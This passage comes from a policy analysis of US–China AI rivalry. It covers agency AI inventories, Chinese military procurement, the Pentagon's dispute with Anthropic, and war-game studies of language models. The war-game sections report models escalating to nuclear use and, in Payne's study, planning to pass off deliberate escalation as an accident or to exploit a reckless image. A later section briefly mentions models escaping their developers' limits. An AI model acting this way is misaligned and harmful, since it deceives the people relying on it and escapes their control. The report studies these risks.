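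IST offers one indirect sign of ignorance. 87% of respondents thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercially available data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. IST suggests that a lack of expertise may explain the mismatch, but a well-informed person could also believe that AI can do this and still worry more about biological weapons.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), based on interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies, concludes that some senior officials may not understand AI or have time to learn about it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in "a handful of companies" while the government is "playing catch-up". According to an earlier essay in War on the Rocks, officials cannot guard against a technology's dangers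 unless they understand it, and this applies especially to senior leaders who don't think of themselves as technical.

### How the US government counts its AI

The United States publishes more about its government's use of AI than most countries do. A 2020 executive order required civilian agencies to list their AI "use cases", such as a chatbot for staff or a program that sorts benefit claims, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects the lists.

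| Year | Use cases reported | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700 | FedScoop |
| 2024 | 2,133 | FedScoop |
| 2024 | 1,757 | OMB |
| 2025 | 3,611 | OMB |

FedScoop counted 2,133 publicly reported federal AI uses at 41 agencies in 2024, but OMB used a lower figure for that year when it announced the 2025 results, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Reported uses therefore grew by either 69% or 105% in 2025, depending on which 2024 figure is used. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses reported for 2025, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, spread fastest. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office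 (GAO), found that generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282 in one year at 11 agencies it examined.

Agencies report on themselves, and some offices don't know what to include. Brookings notes that the 2025 list leaves out anything done through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting operation President Trump set up that year. Agencies must also describe the safeguards on "high-impact" uses, those that form the main basis for a decision. They left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation. According to FedScoop, an earlier GAO review of 20 civilian agencies that had submitted lists found that only five gave comprehensive information for every use. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies as a result.

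Two of the omissions are deliberate. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in consolidated form, because listing every product that contains AI would be impracticable. An agency whose word processor gains an AI assistant in an update may therefore only have to certify that such uses exist. OMB also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose systems matter most to China, so a president could read all 3,611 entries without learning about any weapons.

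### The Pentagon's inventory

In January 2021 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center began compiling a list of the military's AI work because Congress had demanded one. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the center found 685 projects and budget lines involving AI, only 135 of which had appeared in that year's information technology budget as AI activities. An official who looked there first might have missed about four-fifths of what the center found.

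The center's officials, whose job was to count the military's AI activities, told Congress that the list was incomplete. It left out all classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, and GAO reports that the number of missing activities "could not be estimated". The center said it omitted the classified work because the relevant budget documents had not been fully converted into a form its computers could search.

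AI is hard to count because it is usually part of something else. A new missile has its own budget line, but an algorithm that improves an existing missile's guidance may not. GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or common method for tracking it. If the navy classes software that predicts engine failures as AI and the air force doesn't, their totals can't be meaningfully added together.

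The Pentagon has improved since then. It issued a common set of terms in 2023, and GAO later closed its recommendation about the inventory after the Pentagon produced a roadmap, though the roadmap is only a plan for making a complete list. The Pentagon also had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce when GAO reviewed it. In August 2026, the Pentagon still had not finished the guidance GAO requested on how responsibilities are divided within the military, and officials expected to complete it in April 2027. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is adding systems faster than before under Hegseth's strategy.

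### China's commanders and the "five incapables"

China publishes nothing comparable about its military's AI, but the PLA is frank about its officers' shortcomings. In 2015 its newspapers began using the slogan "five incapables". Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, explains in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that it means some officers cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. He reports that the slogan had appeared in 163 PLA Daily articles. The PLA designed its 17 Stride and Firepower exercises of 2016 to address these problems. The Pentagon found the slogan still in use in 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

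The five incapables slogan concerns basic command skills, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that China's commanders don't understand AI. In a more relevant example from Blasko, a battalion commander with China's newest tank lost a 2018 exercise and explained that his unit had studied older tanks but did not "completely understand" the new one. An officer who struggles with a new tank may struggle at least as much with software that changes every few months.

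The slogan is also poor evidence that China's top leaders are ignorant. Blasko told a US congressional commission that such general criticisms are often attributed to the chairman of the Central Military Commission (currently Xi), which indicates that the highest leaders know and approve of them. Blasko thinks the criticisms reveal real doubt about whether the PLA could win a modern war. They show that bad news about training reaches top leaders, at least in general terms. News about a faulty targeting program may not reach them as easily, since an officer might have to admit that an expensive system doesn't work.

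PLA writers also have something to gain from these criticisms. A commander who wants more exercises or better equipment can quote the leadership's own words about incompetence.

### Military-civil fusion and commercial AI

Military-civil fusion makes it harder to know where China's military AI comes from. Chinese governments have tried to connect civilian and defence industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007. Xi has made it a central part of his defence programme and wants technology to move from civilian firms to the army as well.

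*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers the PLA's AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The suppliers included newer firms, well-known arms manufacturers, and universities with old links to the military. The 2,090 awards that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Neither Xi nor a general in charge of a region is likely to see a contract of that size.

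McFaul and colleagues could see only what the PLA had published, so they almost certainly undercounted. They also warn that the ownership of Chinese companies can be very hard to trace, and they could not determine whether the fusion policy had brought in new suppliers. In an earlier study, CSET found 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 military procurement records from 2020. The two samples are too different to show how fast China's military AI has grown, but both suggest that the PLA buys most of it through small, ordinary purchases. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA makes its requests so specific because it wants to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry.

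The United States has no policy of that name, but its civilian and military AI are also closely connected. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year. Many of them use models from companies that also supply the Pentagon. In August 2025, the Chinese government set a target for new smart devices and AI agents to be in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027. Leaders who set such a target almost certainly know that AI is spreading, but they may not know where it is being used.

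### Models that only their makers have seen

The strongest AI systems are inside a few companies. In Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models far more capable than any available to the public, and some said the models were hard to control even during testing. Axios had reported on one such model in August, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model.

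Outsiders cannot judge the race between the two countries by comparing public models. Epoch AI's estimate that China was seven months behind could be too low if American companies are holding back better models, or too high if Chinese companies are. In *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs non-public models and that outsiders have "limited visibility" into them. A cautious planner in either capital will suspect that the other side is more advanced than it appears.

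The clearest example of hidden capability came in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat.

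So for some time, employees of two companies knew something about internet security that their president did not. The voluntary system worked in this case because the companies came forward promptly. A year earlier, CNAS had warned that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough once companies had more to lose by it.

Once officials knew about the encryption flaws, they explained them badly. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own statement calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)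 describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled the markets. Both statements can be true, since a weakness may endanger government secrets long before it endangers ordinary users, but a Chinese official had to work out which one Washington meant.

A government that knows of such a weakness can use it to protect its own networks or to read someone else's messages. Beijing knows that American officials have the details, but it cannot see what they do with them. Anthropic and OpenAI advised everyone to move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, and Chinese organisations can do so too. Until those organisations have moved, Chinese leaders have reason to fear how the Americans might use what they know.

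### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic while using its model, Claude, in military operations. A caption in Brookings' study cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Claude, through a contract with the software firm Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. In March, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) described Claude as central to the American campaign in Iran.

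Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

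The dispute is some evidence that American leaders know what their military is doing with AI. Senior officials argued over the terms on which the military could use a particular model and rejected limits the supplier had proposed. The dispute also shows how much these leaders depend on suppliers. A general may know that a unit uses Claude without knowing how Anthropic has trained the newest version to behave, and the government told the court that this was dangerous.

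The important fact for Chinese officials is that an AI model American companies use for office work also helped in two military campaigns. If a Chinese company's chatbot had done the same for the PLA, many Americans would call it proof that China has no civilian AI.

### What officials believe about AI

Few surveys have asked people in government what they think about AI, and even fewer have tested their knowledge of it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers, a survey of 690 local officials by Horowitz and Kahn. The 2025 paper reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which many local officials felt underprepared and poorly informed about AI. However, these officials worked for towns and counties and do not make decisions about China.

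The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey were closer to those decisions. Among them, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Another 27% were unsure, and most of the rest thought the effect depended on how the two countries used the technology. When IST asked whether Washington should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes and 10% said no.

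An experiment with British politicians shows how beliefs about AI can affect decisions. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes three survey experiments, the last with 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. Participants read about a crisis that followed a Russian invasion of Estonia. They could find a nuclear threat more credible, and be more willing to back down, if an automated system would carry it out. Participants had only a description of the system, so how it really worked could not affect their responses.

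The same paper cites a comparison of 162 experiments run on both elites and the public. The two groups responded in the same direction in over 98% of them, and the effects were of similar size in almost 90%. Elites and the public have differed more on nuclear questions, but the overall similarity gives some reason to look at studies of ordinary people as well. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off only among those who knew most. A short briefing could therefore lead an official who distrusts AI to trust it too much.

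### Teaching the people in charge

The United States has mostly trained specialists and junior staff. The AI Training Act, which President Biden signed in October 2022, required the Office of Management and Budget to create a programme teaching federal employees who buy and manage technology what AI can do, how it works and what risks it brings. This training should help officials question vendors' claims, but it doesn't reach presidents, cabinet secretaries or members of Congress. The Pentagon's 2020 AI education strategy also concentrated on service members in relevant jobs.

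The government also tried to hire people who already understood AI. The Biden administration expected to hire about 250 by the summer of 2024 and planned to add 500 more over the following year. Brookings found that the Trump administration's staff cuts in early 2025 may have reversed some of this hiring, because new employees were the easiest to dismiss. From the start of 2025 to the time of the study, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

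China's Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. The computer scientist Gao Wen lectured on AI in October 2018, and the automation specialist Zheng Nanning did so in April 2025. Xi told officials at every level in 2018 to study the technology and understand how it develops, and he said in 2025 that it brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities.

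China's leaders have at least heard the basic arguments in these sessions, but the sessions don't seem to have made them more cautious about competing. Xi used both to call for faster progress and less dependence on foreign technology. Learning how powerful AI may become gives a leader more reason to fear falling behind. The lectures also dealt with AI in general, so the Politburo could not have learned from them which PLA brigades were using it.

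### How ignorance gets in the way of de-escalation

Suppose an American president wants to reassure Beijing by promising that no AI system will select targets near Taiwan without a human's approval. Before making the offer, the president has to know which systems select targets and how much each one does by itself. Staff ask the armed services, which use different definitions, and the services ask their contractors. If their answer omits some systems, the president may make a promise that is already false.

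The damage depends on how Beijing interprets the mistake when it finds out. Suppose a Chinese analyst is 70% confident that Washington is honest, then discovers a system that Washington didn't declare. The analyst expects a cheating government to produce such a discovery 90% of the time. If the analyst also assumes that honest governments keep good records, and would produce one only 5% of the time, confidence in American honesty falls to 11%. An analyst who knows how poor such records are might put the chance for an honest government at 60%, and would still be 61% confident. The two analysts would therefore disagree about whether the omission was a lie or an oversight. But even 61% is below the two-thirds confidence that restraint needed in the earlier example with lower stakes.

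Accidents create a similar problem but leave much less time to solve it. If an American AI agent disables a Chinese port's computers, Chinese leaders will want to know within hours whether it was an attack. To answer, the White House has to find out whether the agent was American, who was running it and what instructions it had. This can be difficult even for the company involved. In July and August 2026, several AI models broke out of the limits their developers had set and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the published accounts varied in detail and rigour, and ask what the models' test instructions had said. If a president denies responsibility before anyone has checked, and the denial proves false, Chinese leaders will be less likely to believe the next one.

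Leaders also have to decide whether a rival's civilian system is a military one. American officials may learn that a Chinese logistics company once won a small PLA contract and treat all its products as weapons. Chinese officials may do the same with Claude. Each government would judge better if it knew how its own side works. A president who thinks of Claude as a private company's office tool, and doesn't know about its use in Venezuela, will find Chinese suspicion of it absurd and may conclude that Beijing is looking for an excuse. This is close to Acheson's mistake over NATO. Leaders who don't know their own systems can therefore also have less security dilemma sensibility, because they cannot recognise a fear as reasonable without knowing what caused it.

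### Secrecy, self-interest and choice

Much of leaders' apparent ignorance may be secrecy. The government chose to leave weapons and intelligence out of the public inventories, and some officials know what was omitted. The US government also knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did. In cases like these, a better inventory would inform voters and academics, but leaders might learn little from it. They could already tell Beijing more, but have decided that the information is more valuable kept secret. The Pentagon's incomplete list of 2021 is different because the people compiling it could not estimate what was missing.

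Self-interest can also keep information from reaching leaders. An agency that labels a system high-impact has to document its safeguards. Brookings found that agencies removed the stricter label from 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agencies said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be true, and the Trump administration had narrowed the definition, but removing the label also saved the agencies work. A company likewise gains little from telling officials about a model's faults while trying to sell them the model.

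The strongest rival explanation is that leaders understand the risks and choose to compete anyway. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan writes that it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without talking about the risks. He knew the dangers but still competed, as did Hegseth when he accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Of the practitioners in the IST survey who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable, yet only 32% favoured putting safety ahead of speed. In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner conclude that the main problem is a "gap between judgment and action".

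Leaders' ignorance explains little about why the two countries compete, since they have heard the warnings and some have written them. It would matter more if they tried to stop, because a government has to know what AI systems it has in order to limit them, even though it can race without knowing. Assembling that knowledge takes a long time. In March 2022, GAO asked the Pentagon to settle which parts of the military are responsible for what in AI. The Pentagon agreed, and will have taken five years to do it if it meets its current deadline.

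## War games and simulated crises

No publicly known military crisis between the United States and China has yet depended on how an AI system behaved, so researchers use war games to study how one might unfold. In a war game, people play leaders or commanders, read a description of a crisis and choose what to do. The organisers then tell them what happened next, usually over several rounds. Since about 2023, some researchers have also given these roles to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

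Games with human players can expose a misreading, because the organisers can ask both teams afterwards what they thought was happening. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door simulation he helped organise in the 2010s. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team, who thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit. AI played no part in the game, and both teams agreed on where the ship was. If the Americans had instead changed the settings on a fleet of drones, the Chinese team would have had to guess both what had changed and why.

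### Not knowing a rival's AI

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games to test directly whether military AI makes crises worse. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the games, which involved 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of an imaginary country, Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers assigned players at random to two groups. One group received intelligence on how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

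In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. Purple then fired cruise missiles at the ally's bases, killing four Green advisers, and in the last round it struck Green's own satellites, radars and airfields. The two groups did not differ significantly on most measures, including how forcefully they responded at first, which parts of Purple's command network they attacked, and how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS concluded that players' reasoning ran counter to the claim that AI triggers a security dilemma.

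The game was poorly suited to testing that claim. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them cannot show what AI itself does to a crisis. A spiral also requires two sides that react to each other, but the researchers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that it would escalate whatever the players did.

With 29 players, the game could also have missed large effects. If ten of 15 players in one group had chosen a harsh response and only four of 14 in the other (67% against 29%), the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

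CSIS did find one statistically significant difference. In the last round, the players who did not know how Purple used its AI chose a stronger conventional response, arguing that they should "escalate to de-escalate". Members of this group also thought the crisis would have been more stable if the two sides had understood each other's AI. This fits Jervis's argument that states are more dangerous to each other when they cannot tell what each other's arms are for. But CSIS made at least six comparisons. If they were independent, there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck, so somebody should repeat the game with more players before governments rely on this result.

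### Machine speed

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the American think tank RAND, Wong and colleagues ran a war game about a conflict in East Asia in which AI and autonomous weapons were common. They report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. They also expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

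Suppose both sides let their drones return fire without human approval. One drone's software classifies a warning shot as an attack, and the drone fires back. The other side's drones return fire within a second, and both fleets may have lost dozens of aircraft before either commander hears about the first shot. Nobody decided to escalate, but each commander now has losses to explain and a rival who appears to have started a battle.

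RAND's players also used autonomy as a signal, setting their systems to different levels of it to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Such a threat works only if the other side sees it. In a war game, the organisers can announce a setting to the other team. In reality the change would be invisible from outside, so a commander would have to tell the enemy about it and hope to be believed. The enemy might also fail to notice when a commander puts humans back in control to calm things down.

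RAND calls the study exploratory. One game is enough to show that machine speed can cause unintended escalation, but not how often this would happen.

### Experts and language models near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, into an imaginary crisis near the Taiwan Strait. An American carrier group faced many small boats from China's maritime militia, and the teams advised the US president on when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as accurate and the crew as well trained. In the second round, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

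China's attitude significantly affected what the experts chose, but Lamparth and colleagues detected no significant effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. With only 48 teams, they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the experts had the relevant facts about their own weapon, so the result gives some reason to doubt that better briefings about AI will make leaders more careful.

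The researchers then gave the same crisis to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model played 80 games for each version of the experiment, writing a discussion among imaginary team members and then stating the team's choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models did so for fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

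In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The clearest warning is how often a de-escalatory choice in the first round was followed by an aggressive one in the second. This happened 65% of the time with human teams, 73% with GPT-4, 85% with GPT-3.5 and 86% with GPT-4o.

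Instructions could also backfire. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis with China. The model may have given more weight to the first two, which the president had ranked higher, but a commander who added the third to keep the peace would not have expected this result.

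The models were also poor at imitating particular kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues told them that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, or that every member was an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the teams' choices. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that they must argue, so a president who asked such a model for a debate would have heard little disagreement.

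### Models playing models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran war games with language models instead of human players. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, among others. According to Discover Magazine, one model played all the countries in each game, choosing among actions that ranged from sending messages and building trade links to invading and launching nuclear attacks. The models tended to build up arms against each other and escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Because each model played only against copies of itself, the study cannot show how an American model and a Chinese one would deal with each other.

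The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which CSIS built with Scale AI, tests models with separate questions about policy choices instead of a continuous game. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026, reports that across 66,473 data points, the Chinese model Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45% of the time. Two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory, and China's DeepSeek came next. Some models also recommended escalation more readily to the United States, France and Britain than to Russia or China.

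The 45% is hard to interpret by itself. A model choosing at random would pick the escalatory option half the time with two options and a third of the time with three, and CSIS gives no figure in the article for how often human experts would escalate. Escalation may also have been the sensible answer to some of the questions.

CSIS opens the article by warning about China's models, "particularly DeepSeek", although two American models escalated more than DeepSeek did on this benchmark. A follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models supports the warning better. In nuclear crises, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and DeepSeek and Qwen threatened to use them about 20% of the time, more than any other model. But neither study shows what the PLA's systems would recommend. An American official who read only the opening could conclude that Chinese military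 AI is unusually prone to escalation, and might want faster American systems in response.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested more recent models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

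The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne's rules made concessions unattractive. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted such threats to work had a reason to use one. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne replies, correctly, that the three models behaved very differently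 under the same instructions. The rules may explain why every model escalated, and differences in training may explain why some escalated more than others.

Payne's 95% is not directly comparable to the 10% that CSIS found for DeepSeek, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them. If each choice had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. This does not explain Payne's result, since his models were different and reacted to each other, but it shows how a modest rate of dangerous advice could add up in a long crisis.

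GPT-5.2's behavior varied more with the circumstances than the other models' did. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When a deadline meant that holding back would lead to certain defeat, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Tests without deadlines would have made it look safe. GPT-5.2 also played one game without a deadline against a copy of itself, and in 40 turns neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. This resembles a successful Stag Hunt, though trust is easiest between identical players.

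Some of Claude's written reasoning is relevant to whether awareness of the security dilemma produces restraint. In one game, Claude described "a classic security dilemma spiral" and chose to de-escalate. In another, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched several nuclear strikes. Its stated reason was that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere. A model's account of its reasons may not reveal what produced its choice, and people may behave differently. Still, the second game resembles the case of a leader who understands the danger and competes anyway.

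Payne also introduced accidents. Between 5 and 15% of nuclear-level actions turned into something more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of games, which mostly reflects the setting, since 20 such actions at 10% each give an 88% chance of at least one accident. Claude considered that an accident of its own might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was reckless. A government that truthfully explained an accident would have to convince a rival who knows that some governments would pass off deliberate escalation as an accident.

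### How old the models are

| Study | Models named in the results | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat | 3 to 4 years |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2½ to 3½ years |
| CFPD benchmark | Qwen2, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek | About 2 to 3 years |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 1 to 1½ years |

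All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026. A military that followed Hegseth's rule of adopting new models within 30 days of release would have replaced every one of them, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current model would advise. The sensitivity to wording and circumstances may persist in newer models, since Lamparth and colleagues found it in models from 2023 and Payne found it again in models from 2025, in very different games.

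### Stakes, scripts and missing Chinese players

Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that language models may lack it. Experts playing a war game lack most of it too, because nobody dies in a game. This could make them bolder than real leaders, but they could also be more cautious if colleagues are watching and they want to look responsible, and there is no way to tell from a game which is happening.

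The organisers also decide much of what players can do. CSIS's players chose from a fixed menu, and Lamparth's teams could advise against using the AI weapon but could not prevent it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that most war games presented as analytic have too few runs and control too few variables, and that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to assess. RAND's single game and CSIS's 29 players are typical of the field.

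For a US–China crisis, the most serious gap is the lack of Chinese players. Lamparth and colleagues had participants of many nationalities but acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective, and CSIS wanted more players from outside the United States. Their results are evidence of how people like American officials might act, but they can't show how a PLA officer would react to the same misfire. Understanding a spiral requires knowing how both sides would react. Swaine's simulation included a Chinese team, and without it the Americans would not have learned that they had frightened the Chinese side.

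Organisers who cannot recruit Chinese officers may be tempted to have an AI play China. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) tested an AI-powered adversary in a NATO game about an Arctic crisis. The models in Lamparth's study could not distinguish a team of pacifists from a team of sociopaths, and a model with that flaw would be a poor stand-in for a particular foreign leadership. Newer models may do better. But if a model's training data on Chinese leaders comes mainly from Western writing, American officials would be practising against their own idea of China and might come away more confident in it.

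Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that games are valuable for showing how and why players decide, as well as what they decide. On that view, even a game run only once can be useful, because it may reveal a question nobody had thought to ask. In one exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants considered a Chinese crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. An American company then claimed to have built it. Participants found they had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true before deciding how to respond. In another exercise, members of a mock National Security Council responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND reports that they needed above all to establish who was responsible.

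## The race to superintelligence and the threat of sabotage

RAND's players had to decide how to respond to a company that claimed to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many people in Washington and in the AI industry expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Some think the first country to have superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage over all others. A leader who believes this will see a rival's laboratory as a threat even before it has produced any weapons.

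### The belief in a lasting lead

Once AI systems can do the work of the engineers who design them, a company could run huge numbers of copies day and night, and each generation could design a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion". A country that was months ahead when the recursion began might soon be years ahead. It could then invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might find a way to disarm other nuclear powers. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

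Other experts doubt this. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects many small steps instead of one leap, with progress much faster in some fields than in others. Factories would still have to make whatever the AI designed. An essay in Lawfare adds that weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, and that software should spread even faster.

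Nobody can settle this dispute in advance, and the belief can shape policy even if it is wrong. In the earlier numerical example, a state needed to be two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before holding back itself, and 86% sure when being left behind became worse. If being left behind is worth −100, because the loser may no longer be able to defend itself, the state needs to be 99% sure. No intelligence agency could offer that certainty about software. A state that believes the first loss is final also can't rely on Jervis's suggestion of splitting a large bargain into many small ones, because it would expect no chance to recover from being cheated.

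The belief reached an official text in November 2024, when the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI a top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2024). The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This claim is much weaker than a claim of permanent dominance, and it hardly justifies a crash programme by itself.

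In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is as much a reason to sell American technology abroad as to reach superintelligence first, although Kulacki reads the plan as a "singular pursuit of AGI". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which would suit either aim. The administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term doesn't show what its officials expect AI to become.

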